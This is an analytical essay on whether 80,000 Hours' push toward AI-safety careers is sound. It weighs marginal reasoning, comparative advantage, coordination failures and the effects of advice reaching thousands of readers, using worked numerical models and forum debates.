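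His account of how he got there doesn't fit the example neatly. He moved from hospital medicine to public health in about 2012, became interested in the long-term future at around the same time, and began to wonder whether biology, like AI, might threaten it. He didn't describe comparing himself with other people who could have taken the job, and nobody has published an estimate of what he would have achieved in AI. If he would have done less good there than in biosecurity, he resembles the second version of Ben, and personal fit is enough to explain his choice without comparative advantage.

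Both fields also aim to prevent global catastrophes, and 80,000 Hours ranks both near the top of its list, so someone who accepts that list would think Lewis gave up little. Critics are asking about a division of labour across a wider range of causes. A stronger example would be someone who could do excellent work on AI and believes that AI matters most, but stays at a malaria charity because she would be harder to replace there. We would need evidence from more than one doctor's career to know whether people often make that choice.

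### The demand for each kind of work

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Comparative advantage in the talent market* argues that people should give priority to personal fit even if it leads them into a cause they don't consider a top one. But it adds that the choice also depends on how scarce each skill is. Its example is a biologist with a lot of experience as an activist, and a second activist with less. If the movement against factory farming needs both meat-replacement research and advocacy, the biologist should do the research and leave the advocacy to the other activist, even though the biologist is better at it. If the world had more than enough people for the research and too few activists, the biologist should go into advocacy as well.

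A recruiter for the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the community, gave a blunter warning in another forum post, *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at*. The recruiter sometimes met potential applicants who reasoned roughly that they were the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure database, and that no effective altruist organisation needed that done. They concluded that they should use their comparative advantage by staying where they were, and leave the jobs at the Centre to people with a comparative advantage in those. The recruiter replied that the world sometimes needs a middling graphic designer at one organisation more than a superb database specialist at another.

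The mistake is to look at the supply of skills and ignore the demand for them. A reader of the post showed this by altering a textbook example about the basketball player LeBron James, who can spend two hours either mowing his lawn or filming a commercial for $30,000. In the altered version, James is the best in the world at mowing lawns and earns no more from commercials than any other celebrity does. He should still film the commercial, because his rank at mowing doesn't affect how much a mown lawn is worth.

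The theory itself includes demand. England and Portugal gain from specialising because people in both want wine and cloth, and Ana belongs in biosecurity only if biosecurity has a position worth filling and AI doesn't have a second one that is worth more. The recruiter objects to how people use the idea, and says it leads them astray more often than it helps. This is one recruiter's impression from conversations with potential applicants, and the post includes no count. But anyone thinking about AI careers can make the same mistake. A philosopher can stay out of AI, or a programmer can go into it, because of what they are best at, without asking how many more people the work needs.

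The recruiter advises people to apply anyway, because the person hiring can see the other candidates and an outsider usually can't. One software engineer who read the post had been trying this for engineering jobs without much luck, but had won small prizes for writing, and wondered whether the community had enough good engineers. 80,000 Hours suggests asking those who hire how much the other candidates would achieve in the job, and what those candidates would do if they didn't get it. A recruiter at an AI organisation is well placed to answer the first question, but to answer the second about Ana, she would have to know about the vacancy in biosecurity and how badly Ben would fill it.

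## Whether critics confuse the next person with the whole community

The first reply implies that critics mistakenly read advice meant for the next person as a plan for everybody. Critics make at least four claims, sometimes within one text. They say that not everyone should work on AI, that the next person would do more good elsewhere, that the advice does harm when many people follow it, and that a careers adviser who served every cause will be hard to replace. Only the first of these claims can rest on the mistake that defenders describe.

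### Not everyone should work on AI

The clearest example is a forum post, *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?* (EarlyVelcro, 2019), which went through the main advice article on the organisation's home page cause by cause. The article set aside climate change and nuclear war because they weren't neglected. It gave global poverty and factory farming one sentence, describing them as especially promising for people who don't think anyone can or should focus on long-term effects. That left AI and biological risks, with AI ahead. EarlyVelcro objected that work on poverty or animals can also affect the distant future, by spreading better values and in other indirect ways. EarlyVelcro concluded that, according to 80,000 Hours, "EA should focus on AI alone", and asked whether the movement should really recommend AI safety to everyone.

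The charge of confusion is fair here, because a list that puts AI first for one more worker doesn't imply that a whole movement should work on it, as the model of 100 people showed. EarlyVelcro also wrote that productive research on AI safety is beyond more than 99.9% of the population, which makes the advice almost useless to nearly everyone who reads it. But 0.1% of the world's population is about eight million people, and fewer than 10,000 work on these risks now, so the advice could be right for many more people than the field employs even if it is useless to almost everybody.

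EarlyVelcro misread the advice, but 80,000 Hours had made it easy to misread. Benjamin Todd replied that only two of the article's nine priority career paths were directly about AI safety, and that it also discussed personal fit and coordination. His colleague Howie wrote that the community's focus shouldn't be "anything close to that narrow". But Howie conceded that the page might give the impression that AI dominated, because most of the other paths were about building the movement's general capacity and the page hardly said what the other promising problems were. Another reader found Todd's count slightly disingenuous, since many of the other seven paths could be seen as helping AI safety indirectly.

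Howie also expected AI to take up a smaller share of the organisation's content over the next few years. That may have been true for a while. In 2024, by 80,000 Hours' count, only about 12 of the 38 episodes on its main podcast feed focused on AI. 80,000 Hours then deliberately reversed the trend with its 2025 strategy.

In the discussion of that strategy, one reader said they might be decent at AI safety work but had decided against it, partly because it would make them very anxious. A staff member replied that this was one reason 80,000 Hours doesn't "blanket recommend" the work. Critics who say the organisation recommends it to everyone need to account for statements like this one.

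In a 2024 Vox newsletter, the writer recalls hearing the general form of this objection as a student a decade earlier, that it would go really badly if everyone followed the movement's advice. The writer used to reply that the student group had five members. That fully answers a worry about everyone following the advice, but it depends on the number being so small. The newsletter also discusses what happens when the number is larger.

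### The next person would do more elsewhere

A critic may think that one more person would add little in AI and more in another field. Defenders don't answer this objection by saying that the advice is about the margin, because the objection is about the margin too.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, makes an argument of this kind. One reader summarised it in five steps. The safety work done by effective altruists is small even compared with a single academic subfield. Work on making AI more capable overlaps with short-term safety work, which overlaps with long-term safety work. AI safety is therefore less neglected than its advocates claim. On present trends, academics will probably do more of it, and may eventually contribute far more than effective altruists do.

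The reader accepted most of this but doubted the overlaps were as large as the post claimed. They also thought the conclusion might not matter, because one could say the same of almost any field. That is a good answer if outside help matters about equally in every field. But if AI gets an unusually large amount of help, counting it properly would move AI down a ranking of where the next person should go.

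EarlyVelcro also gave reasons to think that an extra researcher would achieve less than 80,000 Hours expected. If advanced AI was still many decades away, effective altruists would have less influence over it by working on it now. Nobody had a clear idea which safety research was useful, and one leading research organisation had stopped publishing its work, so outsiders couldn't check it. The argument about timing looks weaker now, but EarlyVelcro did not confuse one person with the whole community in making it.

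In the 2025 thread, a commenter called Rocky argued that 80,000 Hours' short timelines counted against its conclusion. If AI could transform the world in five years, people who had spent their careers reducing nuclear risks should be doing their most effective work now, even if they doubted the forecast. Such a specialist would bring years of experience to nuclear policy but very little to AI. 80,000 Hours largely agreed. Cody, a staff member, replied that such work remained really important and fell within the new strategy so far as it affected a world with rapidly advancing AI.

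Another commenter, who was broadly content with the change, made a marginal case for it, arguing that AI might be unusually urgent, while good global health work often takes longer to have an impact. The commenter also thought AI safety might have many more jobs to fill over the next few years than some other causes, but added that this didn't mean people already established in other causes should move. Luisa Rodriguez went further by appealing to people working on other important problems.

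When 80,000 Hours cut back its job board in July 2026, the manager gave the marginal-sounding reason that the expected impact of work on AI had grown dramatically relative to that of work on global health, animal welfare or climate change. The evidence was a run of models, including Claude Mythos, that had improved faster than the manager expected. Fast progress can make the whole field more important, but it doesn't show how much the next recruit would add. To answer a critic who thinks the field is crowded, 80,000 Hours also needs evidence about how far returns to AI work have fallen.

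In one exchange, supporters of AI work made the mistake that defenders find in critics, answering a claim about the value of additional work with one about the total importance of the cause. A commenter called zdgroff, who worked on AI full-time, argued that AI risk beats every other cause only for people who give great weight to the far future, because work against factory farming looks more cost-effective in the near term. Two other commenters replied that AI could kill everyone now alive, so nobody needs an unusual philosophy to care about it. A reader who agreed with them about the danger still downvoted their answer. Zdgroff had already granted that preventing extinction has value, and was asking whether more effort would do more good there than in animal welfare or global health. The two supporters may or may not be right about the ranking, but their reply didn't address that question.

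### The advice does harm when many people follow it

The Vox writer thought that advising a dozen people to apply for a critical policy job might be a great idea, but that advising a thousand to apply would set most of them up to fail. The number of people advised can be the only difference between the two cases, so a critic can accept that the advice is right for the next reader and still object to giving it to a large audience.

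One commenter on the 2025 announcement wanted 80,000 Hours to promote a wider portfolio of causes and careers. If the new focus lasted, few new people might enter other causes for quite some time, and the commenter expected the combined damage to be greater than the total of the individual losses. People in a shrinking field can feel defeated, and without newcomers the field gets fewer new ideas. The fiftieth person to stay away from animal advocacy might make it harder for those who remain to carry on, even if the first hardly mattered. Cody replied at length about AI timelines and the value of explaining AI to more people, but didn't address this point.

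Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, made the harshest version of the claim. He wrote that 80,000 Hours had done a lot of harm by encouraging talented young people to join AI companies to improve their safety cultures from within. He thought this had perhaps had some hope of working ten years earlier. Since then, he argued, the leading companies had all talked about the risks and hired effective altruists but raced ahead anyway, and the recruits had helped them look responsible.

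Miller's claim doesn't confuse one person with many either. A group's effect is the sum of what each successive recruit added, so if the people who joined did harm as a group, at least some of them must have done harm individually, given who had joined before them. If Miller's claim is true, the marginal estimates behind the advice were wrong. But he didn't show that it was true. Without these employees, the companies might have raced just as fast and been more careless.

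Arden, who leads 80,000 Hours' website team, answered that she was much less pessimistic than Miller about AI going well, and that working out how a long pause in development could succeed would fit the new strategy. She didn't defend the earlier placements. The announcement cites working at an AI company as an example of a job where a person can accidentally do a lot of harm.

The same worry applies to organisations. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, another forum post, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now call themselves only people working on AI safety. It also describes a growing sense among the movement's most prominent organisations and people that making AGI go well is practically all that matters. This is one observer's impression, unsupported by figures. But each organisation could make a good marginal argument for moving to AI by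 assuming that the others would stay where they were, and together they could abandon work that none of them wanted the movement to lose.

Niel Bowerman, 80,000 Hours' chief executive, addressed this worry in the thread. He didn't expect the whole community to take the same approach, and noted that the Centre for Effective Altruism planned to keep promoting the movement's principles rather than focus more on AI, which the chief of staff to the Centre's head confirmed. Bowerman also argued that organisations should announce their priorities openly so that others can coordinate with them and avoid single-player thinking. This answer is sensible, and it implies that the decision is safer if other organisations don't copy it. It is harder to know whether individual readers spread out in the same way, since most of them never announce their plans. The effect of giving thousands of people the same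 advice is therefore a separate problem from whether the advice is good for each of them.

### An adviser for every cause is hard to replace

Rocky expected the new direction to be valuable and was excited about it, but objected to losing the old organisation. Others couldn't easily rebuild a careers adviser that covered many causes and had thirteen years of refinement, a high place in search results and the community's trust. Smaller projects couldn't fill the gap in the short term. Rocky would have preferred 80,000 Hours to keep at least a lean version of its old service and launch the AI work under another name.

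Several people described what they stood to lose. An organiser of the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago said that the group asked students finishing its introductory course to sign up for 80,000 Hours' one-to-one advice, and would probably stop doing so. Romain, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, found effective altruism through 80,000 Hours because it was the only well-ranked careers site he saw that was about having an impact. He was quite sure he would have skipped a site about AI. He later made existential risk a top priority, gave more to AI than to any other cause, and co-founded a French donation service that he expected to fund several AI jobs. This is only one case, but it suggests that a broad adviser can recruit people for AI whom a narrow one would never reach.

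Zdgroff cited survey evidence that most people who identify as effective altruists have a top cause other than existential risk. About 30% of all self-identified effective altruists said they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. Arden accepted that the change could shrink 80,000 Hours' audience. She hoped to reach other people instead, including older readers whom the earlier message hadn't attracted. She also thought a smaller audience that better understood the urgency could still do more good.

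One commenter made the institutional objection by arguing that at least one organisation in the movement should give career advice across causes, and that it should be 80,000 Hours. Another replied that at least one organisation should be giving excellent advice on AI careers right now, and that 80,000 Hours should focus on AI because it may be the only one able to do that quickly. Anyone who accepts both arguments has to ask which kind of advice it would be worse to lack, and which another organisation could more easily provide.

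The first commenter then argued that 80,000 Hours' history and reputation suited it better to the general role than to the AI one. This applies the comparative advantage argument from the defenders' second reply to organisations instead of people. Suppose that 80,000 Hours would produce 10 units of good as an AI adviser or 6 as a general one, while a newcomer would produce 7 in AI or 2 in general advice. With 80,000 Hours in AI and the newcomer in general advice, the total is 12. If they swap roles, the total is 13, so 80,000 Hours should stay general, even though AI advice is worth more and 80,000 Hours would be better at it. If the newcomer could produce 4 in general advice instead of 2, the first arrangement would total 14, and 80,000 Hours would be right to switch to AI.

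The dispute depends on how good the alternatives are. One commenter said he would hold an organisation to a stricter standard if it ran shared infrastructure that was naturally close to a monopoly, such as the forum or a university group. He didn't think career advice was like that. Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good already existed, and he saw no clear reason why others wouldn't fill the gap where there were willing advisers, clients and funders. He would have liked more notice, though. Another reader had recently revisited Probably Good's website and found it much improved.

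Even without a monopoly, a large head start can take years to overcome. If AGI is close, a general adviser that needs a decade to earn the same trust will be too late to help during the years 80,000 Hours considers decisive. But a new AI adviser would face the same delay, which is part of 80,000 Hours' case for using its existing website. Arden said the team had considered a second site, perhaps called "10,000 Hours", but that a whole new organisation would take a lot of time and work when the change was urgent. Her main reason against a second site was that an organisation impartial between causes should put forward the problems it thinks most pressing.

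Another defender pointed out that 80,000 Hours had never covered every cause, and had always left out opera and beach cleaning. That answers a charge of inconsistency, but Rocky was asking who would do the work that 80,000 Hours was giving up. That question has since become more pressing. In 2025 the job board's staff described a rough division of labour, with Probably Good leaning towards global health and Animal Advocacy Careers covering animals, but 80,000 Hours still planned to list the best roles in both fields. Since July 2026, people looking for senior posts in those fields have had to rely on the other boards.

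### When supporters of AI work blur the two

An older exchange shows how marginal arguments can mislead people about what those making them want overall. When AI was still a minority interest in effective altruism, the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews left a conference worried that the movement was turning from global poverty to computer science research meant to prevent an AI apocalypse. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that clearly not everyone should work on AI, but that some people thought the right number was "quite a bit above zero".

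A commenter sympathetic to AI work warned that effective altruists could limit themselves by always talking about the single best cause or marginal action. Many people who wouldn't give their next donation to an AI charity would still put some of the world's money into AI safety if they were allocating all of it. Asked only about their next donation, they would look like opponents of AI work. AI has since moved to the top of the ranking, but the ranking still leaves out how people would divide the total. Someone who tells the next graduate to work on AI may also want thousands of people working on malaria and farm animals.

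A commenter in the same discussion went further and said that a focus on marginal cost-effectiveness can lead to "local rather than global optimisation". Suppose a campaign against factory farming needs five full-time staff before it achieves anything. Each of five people, deciding alone, would correctly conclude that joining adds nothing and would go elsewhere, even though the five together might do more good there than anywhere else. The commenter called marginal thinking a good heuristic but cautioned against relying on it too much.

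The charge of confusion therefore answers the complaint that AI work isn't for everyone and EarlyVelcro's inference that the movement should do only AI work. It doesn't answer Rocky's worry about a lost institution, Miller's worry about the people sent to AI companies, or the argument that academics already do much of the work. Answering those requires facts about vacancies, how many readers move into AI work, and how quickly other advisers can grow.

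## Whether the two replies fit together

In their simplest forms, the two replies make opposite assumptions about other people. A defender who says the advice is for the next person treats everyone else's choices as fixed and asks what one more worker would add, while one who says people divide the work by comparative advantage expects others to react. Ana should leave AI for biosecurity only if Ben then takes the AI post. If he stays in biosecurity, nobody does the AI work, and the pair achieve less than before she moved.

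80,000 Hours accepts that the two kinds of reasoning suit different situations. It holds that comparative advantage matters when people coordinate closely with a community to fill a limited number of posts, and that otherwise they should do whatever has the most impact at the margin.

80,000 Hours thinks that single-player reasoning, which treats everyone else's choices as fixed, works well when a person's actions are too small to affect others, or when the others don't care what she does. For example, if the other donors in a field give to charities they feel attached to, they will give the same amounts whatever she does, so she can predict where their money will go and fund the best charity they have missed.

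### If Dave won't move

Carlie and Dave had one research post and one outreach post to fill, and they did best, with 8 units in total, when Carlie did outreach and Dave did research. 80,000 Hours then supposes that Dave will do outreach whatever happens. A second person in outreach adds nothing, so Carlie would contribute 0 units there and 2 in research. She should therefore do research, and her 2 units plus Dave's 4 make 6.

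Carlie's abilities are the same in both cases, but the right job for her depends on whether Dave will move. If she acts on her comparative advantage and he doesn't act on his, the total is only 4.

Carlie reacts to Dave if she goes into research because she sees that he has already taken outreach. People can end up in different fields without such reactions, but defenders of the advice need them to explain why the right people end up in each field.

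Responsiveness is the degree to which other people change their choices in reaction to yours. Prices produce it in trade, but not among people who choose jobs to do good. There, 80,000 Hours says, responsiveness depends on how well information about what is needed spreads, whether people act on it, and how much they agree about what is best. It thinks the effective altruism community is at least somewhat responsive, because people eventually learn which roles are most needed and some are willing to fill them.

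### A wider margin

80,000 Hours reconciles the replies by telling people to "define the right margin". A person's marginal impact should include whatever others do differently because of her choice. This is still marginal reasoning, because it is about what one person's decision changes, but it no longer assumes that everyone else's choices stay the same.

To apply this, 80,000 Hours recommends the portfolio approach, a name it takes from Owen Cotton-Barratt. A reader first lists the best opportunities open to the whole community, then works out how people should ideally divide themselves among them. Finally, she looks for the choice that would do most to move the community towards that division over the coming years.

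The ideal division is an allocation of the whole community, which the first reply seemed to make unnecessary. A defender who gives only that reply can decline to say how many people should work on AI, because the next person doesn't need to know. But a defender who uses the portfolio approach to combine the replies needs at least a rough answer, so a critic can reasonably ask for one. 80,000 Hours has published illustrative shares for a community's causes, but its 2025 announcement set no target for AI.

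Moving towards the ideal also requires care. In the best arrangement Carlie works in outreach, but she does harm by moving there if Dave won't leave. 80,000 Hours warns that a community may be so far from its ideal that individuals should choose differently than they would if everyone else were choosing well. It also concedes that the ideal is very hard to work out and that not everyone is prepared to change.

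### Amy, Bob and the job they both want

In its early years, 80,000 Hours emphasised replaceability, the idea that someone else would often do your job if you didn't. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) repeats the organisation's early example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. She seems to save 100 lives, but if she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the job, so her real impact is smaller. The 2011 defence of banking relied on the same idea.

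By 2015, 80,000 Hours was giving the idea less weight, partly because skilled jobs often stay empty when a candidate turns them down. Todd (2017), in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, apologised for talking loosely about it and said he wanted to "stamp it out". He explained that some charities had donors ready to pay for anyone good enough to hire, so a candidate who said no left them with one fewer employee. Even a fully replaceable candidate who took a job would free the person who would otherwise have been hired to do something else.

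80,000 Hours turns this into a formula. Suppose Amy is considering a job that Bob might take if she doesn't. Her impact is the value of the job, minus the value that would have come about anyway, plus the value of what Bob does instead.

For example, suppose the job is worth 10 units whoever does it, and Bob has an 80% chance of taking it if Amy turns it down. A single-player estimate of her impact is 10 minus 8, or 2. But if Bob's other option is a job worth 6, Amy also has an 80% chance of freeing him to do it, which adds 4.8 and brings her impact to 6.8.

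| Chance that Bob would take the job | Value of Bob's other option | Single-player estimate | Estimate that counts Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 6 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose Amy could instead take a job worth 5 that nobody else would fill. If Bob has an 80% chance of taking the first job, the single-player estimate is higher for the job worth 5, whatever Bob's other option is worth. Once she counts the value of what Bob would do instead, she should take the first job if his other option is worth 6, but not if it is worth 3.

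The formula also gives the comparative-advantage answer for Carlie and Dave. If Carlie takes the outreach post and Dave moves to research, she adds 7, Dave's 4 in outreach is lost, and he produces 1 in research, so her impact is 4. In research she would add 2. Marginal reasoning and comparative advantage therefore agree, provided that Dave moves to research and Carlie counts what he produces there.

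What Bob does next is worth little to Amy if he doesn't share her aims. The forum post *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that a competitive job open to supporters of any cause may be worth less than it seems to someone whose priorities differ from the other applicants'. For example, an applicant who cares mostly about AI might beat someone who then goes to work for a malaria charity, and she would value that work less than a malaria specialist would.

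Freeing one person can also start a chain, because Bob's next job may free a third person, who frees a fourth. Todd says that the chain stops at a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, or at the best opportunity nobody in the community would have taken. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* gives a real example. Several candidates for a research job at 80,000 Hours worried that they were replaceable and didn't join. Rob Wiblin did join, but he had to leave his post as executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague gave half his time to replacing him, and the colleague's own project then had to look for a new director. If another candidate had accepted, the organisations would have avoided two disruptive handovers. The candidates could hardly have predicted this, which makes the formula hard to use.

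### When everyone does their best and the group still fails

The philosopher Donald Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, gives a case that the wider margin doesn't solve. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The value of the outcome depends on who pushes:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
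| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, the outcome is worth 6. Whiff can't improve on that, because pushing alone would reduce it to 0, and the same is true of Poof. Each has done the best he can given what the other does, but if both had pushed, the outcome would have been worth 10.

Regan examines act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other available act would have better consequences. He argues that a group can achieve its best outcome only if every member meets this standard, but that it can still miss that outcome when they all do. He already counts other people's reactions as part of each person's situation, but in this case there are no reactions to count.

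Regan accepts that in some sense both men obviously should push, but he argues that act-utilitarianism doesn't explain why, since they also satisfy it if neither pushes. Promising each other to push doesn't settle the matter either, because Whiff should keep his promise if Poof will keep his, and break it otherwise.

80,000 Hours' own example has the same structure. With Carlie in research and Dave in outreach, the total is 6. It falls to 4 if only Carlie moves and to 2 if only Dave moves, but rises to 8 if they swap. Both could be willing to swap and still stay where they are, because each correctly judges that moving alone would lower the total.

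Another of 80,000 Hours' examples can go wrong in this way. GiveWell researches charities and The Life You Can Save promotes its research. Together they raise $10, but neither would raise anything without the other. Each costs $6 to run, so the community spends $12 to raise $10 and would have been better off if neither had started. But once one of them has committed its $6, the other's $6 brings in the whole $10, so it looks well worth spending. 80,000 Hours recommends judging such organisations as a single entity, which avoids the mistake.

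In 80,000 Hours' earlier article, the author doubted that problems of this kind are common. Two hunters who can catch a stag together, but only rabbits alone, will normally talk and go for the stag. He thought the danger was that they might not know the stag was there. This is a good answer for colleagues, and Todd and Matt decided who would run 80,000 Hours in much this way. It is less reassuring about readers of a careers website. Talking helps when it gives each person good reason to expect the other to do their part, and most of these readers never have that conversation.

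Regan proposes that each person find out who else is willing and able to cooperate, then do their part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside it as given. This resembles the portfolio approach, but the plan covers only the people who will carry it out. Carlie, for example, would ask Dave before choosing outreach on his behalf.

Philosophers still disagree about whether cooperation needs a principle of its own. When a critic in the London Review of Books complained that effective altruism is too individualistic, the Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan answered, "I am neither a community nor a state," meaning that he could decide only what he himself would do. Todd agreed, but thought the critic had a point, because people who look for the best individual action can overlook actions that are better once others respond. Hayward (2023) goes further in *Doing Our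 “Best”?*, arguing that altruists who each follow individual reasons often do worse than those who follow "team-reasons", which concern what they should do together. He thinks utilitarians should treat both kinds of reason as fundamental, and rejects the reply that team-reasons are only rules of thumb for finding the best individual act. McMahan is right that Whiff controls only one button, but Whiff still needs some reason to expect Poof to push.

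### What defenders can consistently claim

If responsiveness is low, defenders can keep the first reply but should mostly give up the second. A reader should look at where people are, assume they will stay there, and go where she would add most. Some people will still end up outside AI because of personal fit, or because of diminishing returns if readers can see which fields are full. But nobody should leave AI in the hope that someone better suited will arrive, and defenders can't promise that others will fill the gaps people leave in other fields when they join AI.

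When other people are only partly responsive, defenders can give both replies if they allow for the chance that others won't react. Suppose Dave is in outreach and Carlie is deciding whether to join him. If she does, the total will be 8 if he then moves to research and 4 if he stays. If she does research instead, the total will be 6, so she should choose outreach only if he is more likely than not to move.

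The speed of the reaction matters as well. If Dave takes a year to move, the pair produce 4 units in the first year and 8 in each later year, so Carlie needs two years to match what she would have achieved with 6 a year. A defender who expects AI to transform the world within a few years can't rely much on gaps closing if that takes a decade.

If the community is fully responsive, everyone is willing to swap into any job above the common bar. The second reply is strongest in this case, and people who could do excellent AI work may be right to go elsewhere. But defenders can no longer set aside questions about the whole community by saying that the advice is for one person. They have to say how they want people divided among jobs. Someone also has to propose the swaps, or people may stay in an arrangement that none of them can improve alone.

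At any level of responsiveness, defenders have to apply the same test to the job a reader takes and the one she leaves. Suppose she moves from a malaria post worth 6 to an AI post worth 10. If both posts would be empty without her, the move gains 4. If the AI post would be empty without her, but the malaria charity finds an equally good replacement whose time would otherwise have achieved nothing, the move gains 10. If the AI organisation would have hired someone just as good and the malaria charity can't replace her, the move loses 6, offset by whatever good the other AI candidate does elsewhere.

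A defender may have grounds for treating the two posts differently. Todd reports that when 80,000 Hours asked 12 organisations in the community whether they were shorter of people or money, most leaned towards people, but the animal charities leaned more towards money. That suggests an extra worker was worth less to the animal charities at the time. But the survey was small and is now about a decade old, so it doesn't show whether anyone would take an animal campaigner's place today.

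## When the same advice reaches thousands of people

An adviser who publishes career advice may lead dozens of people to change fields at once, while each reader who follows it changes only their own. The adviser can still reason marginally, by comparing what happens if she publishes with what happens if she doesn't. But that difference is the combined effect of all the moves, which she can't work out from what one more person would add to a field.

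In the model of 100 people, where total value is 2√x + √y with x people in AI and y elsewhere, advice that is right for any one person can do harm if too many follow it. With 70 people in AI and 30 elsewhere, the total is 22.21, and the adviser would be right to tell any one of the 30 to move. If ten of them move, the total rises to 22.36, the highest possible. If twenty move, it falls to 22.14, which is lower than before she published her advice. The total ends up higher than it started if up to 18 people move, and lower if 19 or more do.

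So she has to estimate how many readers will act. If each of the 30 has a one in three chance of moving, she should expect ten to move, and if the chance is two in three, she should expect twenty. The article is the same in both cases, and so are the figures each reader would check before deciding. Two advisers can also overshoot together. If ten moves would give the community its best split, and each adviser persuades ten people without knowing about the other, twenty will move while each adviser thinks the split is right.

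Overshooting requires many people to decide at once or to rely on outdated numbers. If people moved one at a time and checked the current numbers first, the eleventh would see that she should stay.

### People in training

An adviser's numbers go out of date because retraining takes time. Suppose it takes two years to retrain for AI work, and ten people a year leave another field to do it for as long as she recommends it. Each year she counts only the people already in jobs, so she misses those still retraining.

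In the first year she counts 70 people in AI and 30 in the other field, and recommends AI. Ten people leave the other field to retrain. A year later she counts 70 in AI and 20 in the other field. One more person would still add slightly more in AI (0.119 against 0.110), so she recommends it again, and ten more leave. In the third year the first ten start work in AI, and she sees that the other field is short of people. She changes her advice, but the second ten are halfway through their training and join AI a year later.

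| Year | In AI | Elsewhere | In training | Total value | Total if she had counted trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 21.21 | 21.21 |
| 2 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 19.90 | 21.21 |
| 3 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 21.05 | 22.36 |
| 4 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 22.14 | 22.36 |

If she had counted trainees, she would have stopped after the first ten. Even then, the community would have needed more than 13 years of the new arrangement to make up the loss from training, because it would lose about 1 unit of value in each of the two training years and gain only 0.15 a year afterwards. Starting from a 50/50 split, where AI is much shorter of people, the same ten would make up the loss in about two and a half years. Retraining established workers is therefore unlikely to be worthwhile when the field is already close to its best size and time is short. Students who would have spent those two years studying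 anyway don't cause the same loss. In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours asked people in every cause to consider whether they should aim for results sooner.

### How many people 80,000 Hours moves

By early 2026, 80,000 Hours had reached more than 10 million readers and advised more than 7,500 people one-to-one. More than 3,000 people had told it that they had significantly changed their career plans because of it and expected to do more good as a result, an average of about 200 a year since 2011. The figure is self-reported, covers every cause, and doesn't show what these people would have done otherwise.

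Whether 200 people a year is a lot depends on the size of the fields they join and leave. If they all joined a field of 10,000, they would add 2% to it each year. In its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours said "only a few thousand" people were working on the largest risks from AI, compared with millions working on conventional social issues. The same 200 people would add nearly 7% to a field of 3,000 and would be 0.02% of a field of a million.

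The same comparison applies to the fields they leave. Suppose each doubling of a field's workforce achieves the same amount, as in 80,000 Hours' old definition of solvability, and 100 people leave. The value of one more worker then rises by 0.01% in a field of a million people and by 25% in a field of 500. Global health as a whole is nearer to the field of a million, because it includes doctors and nurses all over the world. But a malaria charity that loses four of its ten managers can't replace them with nurses, so for some roles the relevant field is much smaller than the whole cause.

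80,000 Hours says it has helped 1,000 or more people move towards work on AI risk, and they may make up a tenth of that field or more. An adviser with this much influence can't treat the field as fixed, as a single reader can. The advice could still have been right, since a small field can gain from every one of those recruits.

Most readers receive the general advice without individual help. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that applications for one-to-one advice rose from 909 in 2020 to 9,444 in 2024, while calls rose from 284 to 1,317, falling from 31% of applications to 14%. 80,000 Hours has since made calls harder to get, which reduced their number by about a fifth. An adviser on a call can ask what someone would otherwise be doing and who else might do it. Readers of a web page can ask themselves the same questions, but they have to find the answers alone. By the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours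 was testing an AI system that gives career advice and helps people prepare for calls, which might narrow this gap.

80,000 Hours says that an additional user costs it roughly nothing on most of its programmes. It also counts language models that serve its intended readers as part of its audience. People can get the ranking from a chatbot without visiting the site, and visitor counts would not include them.

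### Why defenders are less worried

Few readers act on what they read. 80,000 Hours recorded 6.6 million website visits in 2024 but knew of only 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity through its job board that year. It thought the true number might be up to three times as high. Its headhunters carried out 491 searches from 2023 to mid-2025 and learned of 24 placements they had helped bring about. 80,000 Hours also doesn't control who enters the field. In August 2026, it said that roughly half the people hired for roles it ran searches for had never been in its database.

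These figures make it unlikely that everyone will rush into AI, but a tiny fraction of a huge audience can still be many people for a small field. An adviser can therefore have a large influence on hiring there even if almost none of her readers change jobs. When 80,000 Hours surveyed employers in late 2025, it learned of about 181 further placements. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates had come from its job board. The survey also found that the board was sending more weak candidates than in 2024, although employers were as satisfied as before.

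Defenders can also say that new recruits needn't come from other causes. Many of 80,000 Hours' readers aren't effective altruists, and someone who would otherwise have gone into consulting takes nobody away from work on malaria or farm animals. The model supports this argument. If ten people from outside the community join AI when the split is 70/30, the total rises from 22.21 to 23.37. Fifty-two could join before the next one would do more good in the other field, and even after that, each newcomer to AI would still raise the total.

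This answer doesn't cover people whom the advice persuades to leave other causes, and Luisa Rodriguez addressed her appeal to those people. It also assumes that the newcomers wouldn't have taken up another cause. 80,000 Hours reports that in a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 59% mentioned the organisation as important for getting them involved. Some of the people it now introduces to AI might once have read about factory farming on its site and gone to work on that.

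Finally, an adviser can revise her advice, and 80,000 Hours often has. The 2023 edition of its career guide substantially changed the recommendations on building skills and connections, and used Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a cautionary tale about earning to give. Two years later, 80,000 Hours cut its advertising spending after finding that the adverts weren't attracting promising people cheaply enough. In a May 2026 interview that 80,000 Hours published, Benjamin Todd discussed how a new graduate and a senior official should time their efforts differently. An adviser can avoid sending everyone the same way by tailoring advice to differences like this.

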